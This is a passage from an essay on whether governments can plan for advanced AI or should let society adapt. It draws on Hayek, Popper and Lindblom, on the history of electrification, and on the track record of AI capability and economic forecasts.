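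Cowen has also stopped following his own advice not to argue with pessimists on their terms. Early in 2026 a research firm called Citrini briefly shook the stock market with a scenario for 2028 in which AI pushes unemployment above 10%, consumption collapses and a financial crisis follows. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) quotes Cowen calling it "incorrect right off the bat" and complaining that little of it rested on sound macroeconomics. That response is reasonable, because economists can show that a chain of events doesn't hold together without knowing what will happen instead. But an argument about extinction deserves the same kind of response, since it also has steps that somebody could show to be mistaken.

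In his talk at DeepMind, Cowen made many more predictions. He said that adopting AI would take longer than a year or two, but less than the 40 years that electricity needed in the United States. He predicted that perhaps two-thirds of the well-paid professionals who got ahead by following the rules would lose their position within 20 to 25 years, and he thought the overall effect of strong AI was likely to be good. Yet he also said that people should be "broadly agnostic" about any change this big, and then added, "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried." Alexander had wanted him to draw that conclusion three years earlier.

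## Dispersed knowledge and the limits of planning

An official who knew for certain that AI would take over a million office jobs in the next five years would still not know what each displaced worker ought to do next. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist whom Cowen invokes, based his case against central planning on planners' lack of this kind of knowledge. Because his argument concerns missing facts rather than unknown odds, a better forecast of AI's overall effects would not answer it.

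### Why a planner cannot collect the facts

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that the information needed to plan an economy exists only in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces that different people hold. If someone had all the information about resources, methods and people's preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. Hayek accepted planning as such, since everyone plans, and wrote that the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan for themselves.

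Hayek separated scientific knowledge, which people can state as general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He allowed that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, although somebody would have to choose them. Nearly everyone has some of the other kind. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. This knowledge is lost when officials compile statistics for a planning board, because they have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The facts also keep changing, so Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must decide.

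That person knows little about the rest of the economy, and Hayek's answer was the price system. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. Manufacturers everywhere then use less tin or switch to substitutes, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

Hayek returned to the subject in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek 1974), using unemployment as his main example. He blamed it chiefly on a mismatch between what people want to buy and how workers are distributed among industries. He argued that economists could explain how such a mismatch arises but could not calculate the wages or the distribution of workers that would end it. They could make only what he called "pattern predictions". In his analogy, a spectator who knows the rules of a ball game can say what kinds of moves to expect, but to predict the result she would need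 to know the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles. Hayek didn't think computers would change this, because putting the data into the equations was easy and the real difficulty was finding out the particular facts.

Some of the facts a planner would need don't exist yet. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002), the English version of a 1968 lecture, Hayek argued that people find out which goods are scarce or valuable only by competing to supply them. He also argued that workers cannot give a government agency a full list of their skills, because much of their skill is a knack for spotting openings, which they can use only once the market shows them what is in demand.

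Hayek also admitted in the lecture that we can't check how many facts competition fails to uncover unless we already know them, in which case we wouldn't need competition. He therefore relied on a broad historical comparison, in which societies that use competition have done better than those that don't. This is strong evidence against Soviet planning, but much weaker evidence against a market economy whose government also runs training schemes or licenses dangerous products.

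### Future discoveries and small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper, Hayek's friend and colleague at the London School of Economics, had a more general objection to large-scale planning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that no society can scientifically predict what it will know in the future, so no society can predict its own history. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, but neither is true of human societies. The objection would apply especially to a comprehensive plan for the arrival of advanced AI, because the plan's later stages would depend on discoveries that nobody has made.

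If Popper is right, nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance, but people can sometimes predict other useful things about it. In 1965, nobody could have designed a modern computer chip, but the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chipmakers planned around his prediction for decades. Popper would have called this a trend and warned that trends can stop when the conditions behind them change. That risk is a good reason to revise plans regularly, but it doesn't justify having no plan.

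Popper also wanted governments to act. He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government pursues one specific goal at a time so that it can see and correct any unintended effects. He wanted governments to work on widely recognized ills and leave happiness to private effort.

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom came to a similar view by looking at how officials make decisions. In his 1959 article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", he argued that officials facing a complex problem cannot follow the textbook method of ranking all their values, listing every possible policy and comparing the consequences. People disagree about values, and they often discover what they value only when they have to choose between actual policies. In practice, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, see what happens and adjust. A labor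 ministry deciding whether to fund 5,000 or 6,000 more training places doesn't have to agree on what an ideal labor market would look like, and a bad choice would do little damage.

Lindblom admitted that officials who work this way may miss an excellent policy because no series of small steps leads to it. Another political scientist, Yehezkel Dror, raised a more serious objection in 1964. He argued that small steps make sense when present policies work tolerably well and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them are changing much. If AI develops quickly, both will change a great deal. Officials would still learn something from small steps, but what they learned might already be out of date.

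### What a retraining plan would have to know

Tim Worstall applies the argument about knowledge to AI in the Adam Smith Institute's *You can't plan in the face of ignorance*. He is responding to a writer who fears mass unemployment and wants governments to concentrate on reskilling, reindustrialisation and redistribution. Worstall argues that human wants are endless, so labor freed by machines can provide things that were previously out of reach. But he says we have "no clue at all" which of these people will want next. Asking them won't help, because what people say they want differs from what they pay for, so businesses will have to try things and see what sells. In the terms used here, this is ignorance and not just Knightian uncertainty, because some of the future jobs are on nobody's list.

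Suppose 10,000 insurance clerks lose their jobs to AI over two years, and a ministry wants to retrain them. The ministry would have some of the information it needs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measured how workers use generative AI through a nationally representative survey. Officials can learn from results of this kind which tasks the technology has already reached, but the other information they need is harder to get.

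| What the plan needs to know | What officials can learn beforehand | What a market adds |
|---|---|---|
| Who will lose work, and when | Which tasks workers already do with AI | Layoffs and falling wages, often too late to prepare |
| What each clerk can do | Qualifications and job history | Job offers, some for abilities the clerk never thought to mention |
| Which work people will pay for when the courses end | Current vacancies, and slow trends such as an aging population | Today's wages, and which new businesses survive |
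| Whether AI will soon do that work too | How current systems perform on it | Very little until it happens |
| Whether a course helps | Results of a trial with a comparison group | Whether employers pay its graduates more |

The third row, which Worstall has in mind, causes the plan the most trouble, but the market doesn't fully solve that problem either. A clerk starting a two-year course needs to know what the job will pay in two years and can see only what it pays today. If thousands of clerks respond to the same high wage, they may all graduate into a glut. Leaving the choice to them still has an advantage, because they will guess differently and can change course separately. If the ministry sends 6,000 of them into one occupation and AI takes that over as well, all of them have to start again.

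But a clerk with no savings can't afford to guess. The ministry could give each of the 10,000 a grant of $10,000, or $100 million altogether, to spend on any approved course, moving house or living costs while looking for work. It would have to decide who qualifies and keep out worthless courses, but it wouldn't have to predict which occupations will grow.

Worstall's argument is therefore much stronger against some of the three policies he rejects than against others. It is strongest against reindustrialisation, which requires a government to choose a sector. It also works against reskilling if officials pick the trades. It hardly works against redistribution, because a government can pay people who have lost their jobs without knowing what anyone will want them to do next. Worstall dismisses redistribution for another reason, citing work by a Nobel laureate he doesn't name to claim that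 if machines did everything, wages would rise by 200% a year. Such a precise forecast conflicts with his own claim of ignorance. Endless wants also don't guarantee endless demand for human workers, because machines might satisfy the new wants too.

### Planning allocation and limiting hazards

The price of tin is informative because anyone who wants tin has to pay the person who owns it. Suppose a company sells access to an AI model and a customer uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The patients had no part in the sale, so the price of access doesn't reflect the harm to them. Economists call such harm an externality, and further trading won't reveal it unless the buyer or seller has to pay for it.

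In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted bans on certain poisonous substances and compulsory precautions in their use, and he gave factory smoke as an example of damage that prices do not reflect. Much of what a government needs to know about hazards is scientific knowledge, which he thought experts might be best placed to hold. For example, experts can test in a laboratory whether an AI model would help a novice to grow a dangerous virus. Some knowledge of hazards is local, and a nurse may be the first to notice that a diagnostic system fails on certain patients. But unlike news of a half-empty steamer, which is worthless once the ship has sailed, her report will still be useful to a regulator a year later.

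A government can also limit a hazard without planning how everyone responds. In 1990 the United States Congress capped the sulfur dioxide that power plants could emit and let the plants' owners trade permits. Congress had to judge how much pollution was acceptable, but it didn't have to know which plants could cut their emissions most cheaply, because the owners worked that out by trading.

A liability rule requires officials to know even less in advance. Suppose a precaution would cost an AI developer $2 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.4%. The expected saving is 0.6% of $500 million, or $3 million a year. A developer that has to pay for accidents will take the precaution, and no official needs to know that it exists. This is close to Hayek's advice that policymakers act like gardeners, who provide the right conditions for growth, rather than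 craftsmen, who shape every detail. A court needs to know less under strict liability, where the developer pays for any harm it causes, than under a negligence rule, where the developer pays only if it was careless and the court must also decide which precautions were reasonable.

Liability fails where the harm is greater than the developer can pay. If the company in the example has only $100 million to lose, the precaution saves it just $600,000 a year, so it will not spend the $2 million. The government could require insurance, but an insurer would then have to price an accident that may never have happened before, and the odds would again be unknown. After a large enough catastrophe, there may also be no court to sue in. For such cases, a government needs rules that apply before the harm occurs, and it has to know enough to decide what to restrict.

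Restrictions also have drawbacks, and here Hayek's argument counts against the regulator. Officials who delay a model can test it for known dangers, but they can't list the uses people would have found for it. So dispersed knowledge is a reason to keep restrictions narrow and let developers choose how to meet them, but not a general reason to avoid them. The policy researcher Séb Krier objected to central planning of AI in the 2026 dispute over a written plan for superintelligence. Anyone who makes that objection has to say which of the plan's provisions would direct labor and capital and which would only limit harm.

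### Could AI do the planning?

Some planners have long hoped that computers would solve Hayek's problem. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes how Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962 to allocate resources without market prices. The authorities balked at the cost. Hayek granted that an economy could outproduce the market if somebody could collect everything anyone knew in one place and enter it into a computer, but he didn't believe that this could happen.

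Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, asked in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate whether AI had made central planning possible. He found the idea of "AI socialism" superficial, partly because Hayek was concerned with creating information as well as processing it. He also argued that a planner with enough information may still misuse it. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine's grain in the early 1930s, and used it to take as much as he could while millions starved. But Acemoglu worried more that markets might not stay decentralized, because much of humanity could end up getting its information from a model that Google or Microsoft controls. He therefore used Hayek's case for decentralization to argue for regulating those companies.

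Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig think that AI weakens Hayek's argument itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a company with a headquarters and several local managers, and ask who should own the assets. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, they should own the shops as well, because ownership gives them a stronger reason to learn about their customers. This is Hayek's conclusion in the form of a theorem. But cameras, sales records and language models can turn much of that knowledge into data, which headquarters can copy. AI also lets headquarters process more data at once. Their condition for central ownership to be better is

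λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

N is the number of managers, and K is the number of local operations that headquarters can process. λ is how many times as much a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters coordinates the assets, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could produce alone. In a chain of ten shops with α = 0.2, if headquarters can handle data from only two shops, coordination must make effort more than 6.2 times as productive before central ownership is certain to be better. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, that threshold falls to about 1.24.

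Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support the model with evidence from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies was already using a computer system to schedule when its stores mixed dough and baked. The market share of the four largest American retailers has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But these companies buy goods and hire workers at market prices, and learn what sells from their customers' purchases. A planner who replaced the whole market would have no outside prices to work from, so Walmart's success is weak evidence that a country could be run the same way.

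Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto also doubts that a model of a firm supports conclusions about command economies. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he adds that knowledge could also move the other way. A restaurant chain's headquarters has hard-won skills in marketing and supply, and a restaurant owner who got those skills from an AI system might not need the chain. He warns that spreading AI's abilities widely would also spread dangerous ones, which raises the hazard problem again.

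The Cosmos Institute goes further and argues that AI could never gather the missing knowledge, because much of it doesn't exist until people trade. Its example is the Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but the company's co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted it. The example is good but proves less than the institute claims. Morita had seen people carry large stereos to the beach and guessed that they would like a small one. An AI system might make such a guess too, but neither it nor Morita could confirm the guess without putting the product on sale. A planner with a very capable AI would therefore still have to rebuild much of the market, by running experiments in which people spend their own money and by letting many rivals try ideas that the planner thinks are bad.

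The economy would also become harder to model as AI spread through it. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, point out that a planning system would have to predict what other AI systems will do, including how they predict one another. They call this impossible. That may be too strong, since a planner could get by with rough predictions, but the planner's task would still grow along with its computing power.

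AI might reduce the knowledge that markets and planners both rely on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) models people who add a little to what everyone knows when they work out their own problems. An AI agent that gives them good personal advice removes much of their reason to do this. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative gives the example of someone whose AI picks their investments. They have less to gain from studying investing, and over time public knowledge shrinks. If this happened on a large scale, leaving decisions to the man on the spot would be less of an advantage, because he would know less.

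Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect centralization to prevail in the long run, once AI can do nearly everything that people can, but they don't expect it to increase steadily until then. They note that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, when reacting quickly to local information matters more. The transition to advanced AI is likely to be such a period, so even on their account, central planning of jobs and investment would be least suitable during it.

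## Whether earlier general-purpose technologies could have been planned

People who want societies to adapt to AI as it develops often appeal to history. They argue that nobody foresaw the effects of steam, electricity and computers, that societies adjusted to each and became much richer, and that they should therefore adjust to AI in the same way. Someone could accept that the effects were unforeseen and that adjustment went well, and still reject the inference from a few old technologies to a new one.

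### What people failed to foresee

The best-known evidence about foresight comes from *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), in which the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg examined why people misjudge inventions that already work. Lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to the telephone business. Yet the first transatlantic cable to use lasers and glass fiber, in 1988, could carry 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best cable in 1966. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to connect ships and other places that wires couldn't reach, and a future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons. Before 1950, the prevailing view was that a few computers would probably satisfy world demand.

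Rosenberg thought it was understandable that people misjudged new technologies. New inventions are usually crude, and their value depends on later improvements. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long, so Thomas Watson Sr. of IBM may have been right that few people would want such a machine. An invention may also need other inventions before it is useful. The laser was of no use for telephone calls until engineers had made much better glass fiber. People also tend to see a new technology as a supplement to an old one, as when they expected railroads to feed traffic to the canals.

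Even expert panels could be badly wrong about the near future. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft was impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

Rosenberg thought "ignorance" might be a better word than "uncertainty" for such cases. He meant that decision-makers had no useful probabilities, which this report calls Knightian uncertainty. But his examples also include ignorance in the stricter sense of not knowing what the possible outcomes are, since nobody in 1960 counted laser eye surgery among them.

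He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, and it includes at least one correct guess. David Sarnoff, who went on to run the radio company RCA, pictured music and news reaching every household. So it is too strong to say that nobody foresaw it, but a planner would have had trouble picking out Sarnoff beforehand from all the people with other visions.

A more important limit of this evidence is that nearly all of Rosenberg's cases are about uses and markets that people underestimated, and hardly any are about dangers. Some of electricity's dangers were obvious very early. According to *The old AI*, a 2022 forum post on lessons from electricity for AI governance, New York's fire insurers published rules for electrical installations in 1881, a year before Thomas Edison completed his first central power station in the city. *The old AI* warns that it was not written by historians and may contain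 mistakes, but the point doesn't depend on the exact year. Anyone who had seen a spark could guess that bad wiring would start fires, even without being able to list the appliances that people would plug in fifty years later.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr made a related point in his published comment on Rosenberg's paper. Biologists can't predict which species will evolve, he wrote, but they can say that a 300-pound insect would not survive. Negative predictions like this are often enough for a safety rule, though they don't amount to a forecast. But they can miss harms. The engineers who built coal-fired power stations were not worrying about the climate, and the harm to it took most of a century to become a public concern.

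Rosenberg thought that committing early to one large technology project was likely to be wasteful, and he preferred sequential decisions and a deliberately varied portfolio of public research. He criticized American energy policy for neglecting the alternatives to nuclear power, not for funding nuclear power. His evidence therefore counts against a comprehensive plan that picks the winning technology in advance, but not against public programs that fund several possibilities and drop the ones that fail.

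### Forty years to rearrange a factory

A 1990 article by the economist Paul David made electricity the standard example of slow adjustment by comparing the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator. As Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts, David found that twenty years after the light bulb was invented, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

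Warren Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains what factories had to change as they moved from steam to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. Electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883, but most owners just replaced the steam engine with a motor. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Manufacturers removed the shafts only gradually.

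| System | What each motor turned | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Electric line shaft | The old shafts, with hundreds of machines attached | The source of power, but not the layout |
| Group drive | A short shaft for one group of machines | Owners could run one group without turning every shaft in the plant |
| Unit drive | A single machine | Owners could put machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings |

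The largest gains came from unit drive. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that electric motors provided just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output had grown less than one percentage point a year faster than the labor and capital used to produce it. In the 1920s the gap was more than five percentage points a year, and productivity grew faster than in the previous decade in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing.

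Electrification was delayed partly because it rarely paid to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. New industries with no old buildings adopted electricity first. Cheap power from state-regulated regional utilities became widely available only after about 1914. David and Wright add a cause unrelated to electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers more reason to reorganize the work. A planner in 1890 would have had to foresee all of this to predict when factories would electrify.

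Forecasts of the social effects were no better. According to *How They Won the Market* (Wengenroth 1993), early enthusiasts for electric drive hoped it would revive small workshops and end centralized industry. Electric drive instead turned out to be ideal for Henry Ford's assembly lines.

A comprehensive plan for electric factories written in 1890 would probably have put a motor on every line shaft in the country. Most private owners did the same, but because they decided separately, a few firms with new buildings were free to try something else, which others could then copy.

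### What people designed on purpose

Other parts of electrification came about differently. By the end of 1895 the United States had five competing standards for the safe use of electrical equipment, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Growth, challenges, and milestones*. Electrical engineers, insurers and architects met to agree on one. They sent a draft to 1,200 people in America and Europe for comment, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*, and published the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* in 1897. Insurers charged less to cover buildings that followed such rules, so owners had a reason to comply even where no law required it.

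Accidents were a major cause of such rules. *The old AI* reports that deaths from overhead wires led New York to force companies to bury the wires, and that much of the city's electricity was off at New Year 1890 as a result. It adds that Edison used the deaths to argue for a ban on alternating current, which his competitors sold. This kind of adaptation responds to whichever harm is in the news, and interested parties can steer it.

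Officials at the time saw the weakness. In its *Proposed National Electrical Safety Code* (1915), a discussion draft marked "not for adoption," the Bureau of Standards complained that existing rules often covered a type of accident only after it had happened locally, and that thousands of small companies had no printed rules at all. It wanted rules based on wider study, so that a town could learn from a death elsewhere, which is still learning from experience but requires someone to organize it.

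Britain's electricity grid is a stronger example of planning. Works in Progress' *How the world's first electric grid was built* reports that London in 1918 had 50 electricity systems running at ten frequencies and 24 voltages, so a motor bought for one district might overheat in the next. In 1919 Parliament set up regional authorities to persuade suppliers to connect their networks, but the authorities could not compel them, and most suppliers saw little reason to help a competitor. An inquiry in 1925 found that only about 50 of 438 power stations were of a suitable size and efficiency. The following year Parliament created the Central Electricity Board, which built over 4,000 miles of transmission lines in six years. By 1934 the grid served most of the country, according to the Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Board 1926*.

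Defenders of adaptation can fairly reply that Parliament had helped to cause the muddle, because earlier laws confined companies to small areas and discouraged investment by letting local councils buy them out after 42 years. They can also point out that the United States got large, efficient power stations mostly through private mergers. Master clocks made by Henry Warren steadied the American grid's frequency, and according to IEEE Spectrum he was working on a different problem when he found the solution. So a public board was not the only way to get a working network.

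The timing of the British plan matters as much as its existence. A plan written in 1885 might well have chosen direct current, which Edison favored but which could not travel far without heavy losses. By 1926 engineers knew better, but customers had already bought many motors. Grace's Guide records that converting everyone to a standard frequency meant installing over 1.5 million horsepower of new motors on customers' premises, and the whole industry paid for the change through a levy. The cheapest time to set a standard was between those dates, after trials had shown what worked and before too many people had bought the alternatives.

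The public program to bring electricity to American farms had to overcome a different obstacle, which was power companies' doubt that serving farms would pay. Engineers had known how to reach most farms since 1915, according to the Rural Electrification Administration's *Rural Lines—USA*. In 1935, when 89% of farms were still not connected to a power station, an industry committee told the government that very few farms needing electricity for major operations lacked it. About 90% of farms in Germany and Japan had electricity at the time, according to NRECA, the association of electric cooperatives.

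The government responded with loans from the new agency. According to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013), these ran for 25 years at about 3%, half the usual rate, and went mostly to cooperatives that farmers formed. The agency's engineers also cut the cost of a line from $2,000 a mile to $850. A typical project had about 800 customers on 250 miles of line, so this lowered the cost per customer from $625 to about $266. By 1940 the loans had connected more than 956,000 farms, and the share of American farms with electricity rose from 10% in 1930 to over 90% by 1950.

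Kitchens and Fishback compared changes within counties and found that the loans raised crop output and helped to hold up the value of farmland, with little effect outside agriculture. Borrowers repaid nearly all of the money. Some of the farms would doubtless have got electricity anyway once the Depression ended, so the program didn't cause the whole increase. But it succeeded with little need for prediction. Farmers had to show that they could buy power cheaply and repay the loan, and then they decided how to use the electricity. Within three years the agency had counted over 200 uses on farms, including lights in pigpens that kept sows from trampling their young.

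None of these programs was a comprehensive plan for electrification. The closest was Giant Power, a 1920s scheme for Pennsylvania whose backers expected it to renew society as well as industry. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* describes how various interests opposed the scheme and nobody carried it out. Its failure was political, so it doesn't show whether the plan would have worked. The history of electricity supports planning for hazards, shared networks and groups the market was slow to reach, usually after some years of experience. It also supports letting users decide what to use electricity for.

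### Who paid while societies adjusted

Whether adaptation worked also depends on when and whom you ask. Cowen himself counts the Wars of Religion among the results of printing. The last of the great ones ended in 1648, about two centuries after Gutenberg built his press. A German villager in 1640 would not have said that Europe had adapted well, and the cheap books his descendants could read did not compensate him.

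Industrial workers in Britain had a milder version of the same experience. For decades in the early nineteenth century, output per worker grew while wages hardly rose. Economic historians call this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels. Such a pause may last for a person's entire working life. *The pause before the gale*, an article in Faster, Please! that is optimistic about AI, forecasts something like "an Engels' Pause in a minor key" in the next few years.

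Investors lost heavily too. The British railway manias of the 1840s and 1860s produced over 6,000 miles of track and, by the estimate in Works in Progress, cost investors the modern equivalent of £300 to £400 billion. Planners hope to avoid that sort of waste, but the losses fell mainly on people who, unlike the millworker and the villager, had chosen to take the risk, and the country kept the track. Adaptation is easier to defend when the people who lose from it chose the risk or receive compensation.

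### A sample of survivors

Even if societies had adapted perfectly to earlier technologies, the record would be a biased sample, because a civilization can only look back on technologies it survived.

Suppose twenty general-purpose technologies each had the same independent chance p of ending civilization. The chance of surviving all twenty is (1 − p)²⁰, which is about 82% if p is 1% and about 12% if p is 10%. An outsider who picked at random from all civilizations, including those that had ended, and found that the one picked had survived would have evidence favoring 1% over 10% by nearly seven to one. But people inside a surviving civilization will see an unbroken record whichever figure is true, so on a strict view the record gives them no reason to prefer 1% to 10%.

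The strict view may go too far. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a volley from a large firing squad. He could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Survivors can also look for near misses. If steam or electricity had carried a 10% chance of ending civilization, we might expect at least one disaster that came close, but the record instead contains boiler explosions, fires and electrocutions. This is decent evidence that those technologies were never that dangerous. Extending the conclusion to AI requires a further argument that AI's dangers are limited in the same way.

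The choice of examples adds a second bias. Rosenberg deliberately considered only innovations of great economic importance, and most lists of general-purpose technologies are similarly selective. They leave out nuclear weapons, which have produced near misses and which governments never left to trial and error. They also leave out products that governments withdrew because of the harm they did, such as leaded gasoline and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A list of technologies that people kept and profited from can't show how precaution compares with adaptation, because it contains hardly any cases of precaution.

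### Decades or a few years

Adaptation also takes time. In 2026 more than 200 economists, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy* quotes Anton Korinek, who said that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt, but that "AI may give us only a few years."

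Adaptation to electricity went as well as it did partly because electricity spread slowly. The National Electrical Code came out in 1897, fifteen years after Edison's first central station opened. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factory power at that point, so Americans had a common set of safety rules before most of them worked or lived with electricity. If a technology went from rare to nearly universal in five years and the rules still took fifteen, they would arrive ten years after nearly everyone had begun using it.

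Many people reply that AI will spread slowly too. In March 2026, Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, summarized the case from a special issue of The Economist. Electricity took 40 to 50 years to raise productivity on factory floors, and firms now have to reorganize for AI as they did for electricity. The United States had gained about 3 million white-collar jobs since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The number of insurance-claims clerks had fallen by 13% and the number of secretaries and administrative assistants by 20%, but the number of project managers and information-security experts had risen by about 30%. Faster, Please! cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that only about 10% of firms were regularly using AI in late 2025.

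These figures count against the idea that mass unemployment had already begun, but they are less reassuring about what comes next. A firm that "uses AI" may have only given a few employees a chatbot, which is like putting a motor on the old line shaft. The large effects may come only when firms reorganize. The Next Web also reports on a dashboard that tracks 4.6 million workers, run by Erik Brynjolfsson, who organized the economists' statement. It showed employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4% a year while the wider job market looked calm. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, objects that the five ways to measure exposure to AI disagree most where the stakes are highest.

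There are also reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Firms can get it through computers and networks they already own, so they don't have to wait for old buildings to wear out. AI can also help write the software and design the procedures that make it useful, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign factories. Morgan Stanley's analysts thought that AI's abilities were growing faster than firms' capacity to use them. If so, unused abilities are accumulating, and change could be quick once firms learn to use them. Faster, Please! expects disruption to arrive slowly, unevenly and "then eventually all at once," and does not treat this as a problem. But people have less time to adjust when change comes in a rush after a long quiet period than when the same change is spread evenly over the years, unless they use the quiet period to prepare.

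Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that grow with adoption. If one firm in ten uses AI, it can't yet have replaced most clerks. But a criminal needs only one capable system to get help with a cyberattack, and a laboratory could lose control of a model it hasn't released. Those dangers depend on what the most advanced systems can do rather than on how widely they are used. The slow-diffusion reply is a good one for jobs, and The Economist sensibly concluded from it that governments and firms should use the time to help the workers most at risk. That means acting before most of the harm has appeared, which is when the 1897 code was written.

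## How well AI's effects can be forecast

Governments that want to act before most of the harm has appeared need some idea of what is coming. People who favor adaptation often reply that nobody can have one, a claim that can be tested against forecasters' records. Forecasters have predicted fairly well what AI systems would be able to do a year or so ahead, although many guessed too low. They disagree far more about how those abilities will affect the economy, and hardly anyone has a track record of predicting how AI will change people's lives.

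### Good odds on an incomplete list

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, over periods from hours to years. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, though they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Knight thought that one-off events lack a group of similar cases from which to work out the odds. The finding weakens a strict reading of his view, because a forecaster's past forecasts can serve as that group.

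But forecasters can put odds only on outcomes that someone has thought of. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that only 16% of them, about 22, named the event that went on to move markets. The forecasting platforms show that people can often put sensible odds on a listed outcome, but Mouynes's count suggests that the lists often leave out the events that matter. Forecasters therefore seem to cope better with Knightian uncertainty, where the odds are unknown, than with ignorance, where the possible outcomes are unknown too.

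AI systems have also become very good forecasters, and platforms such as Metaculus run contests between them and people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that they are now overtaking the best human forecasters, as people who extend trend lines had long predicted for 2026 or 2027. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining people and AI. These contests use questions that can be settled within months, and nobody has yet scored an AI system's forecasts for 2040.

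### What AI will be able to do

Some long-range technology forecasts have been accurate. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked a panel of experts to grade the list, and reported in 2002 that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had been right, compared with less than half in other fields. Computing followed unusually steady trends in cost and capacity, which Kahn and Wiener could extrapolate.

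AI also follows trends, but they have sped up. METR, a research group, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by how long a person would need to do them. According to Jones, the best system in 2020 succeeded half the time at tasks of about nine seconds, and by June 2024 this had risen to 11 minutes. That is about six doublings in four years. Extending the trend for another two years would have predicted three more doublings, to about an hour and a half, but the actual figure in mid-2026 was 12 hours. The forecast would have been right about the direction but too low by a factor of eight, which is a large error for anyone deciding when a safety rule has to be ready.

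Experts have made similar mistakes. In 2022, 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) took part in a tournament on long-term dangers to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters did equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

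Forecasters may still be underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, asked panelists to predict the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and before the survey closed METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The same panel's median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050, with half of the probability between 2039 and 2065. That range is wide for planning but still informative.

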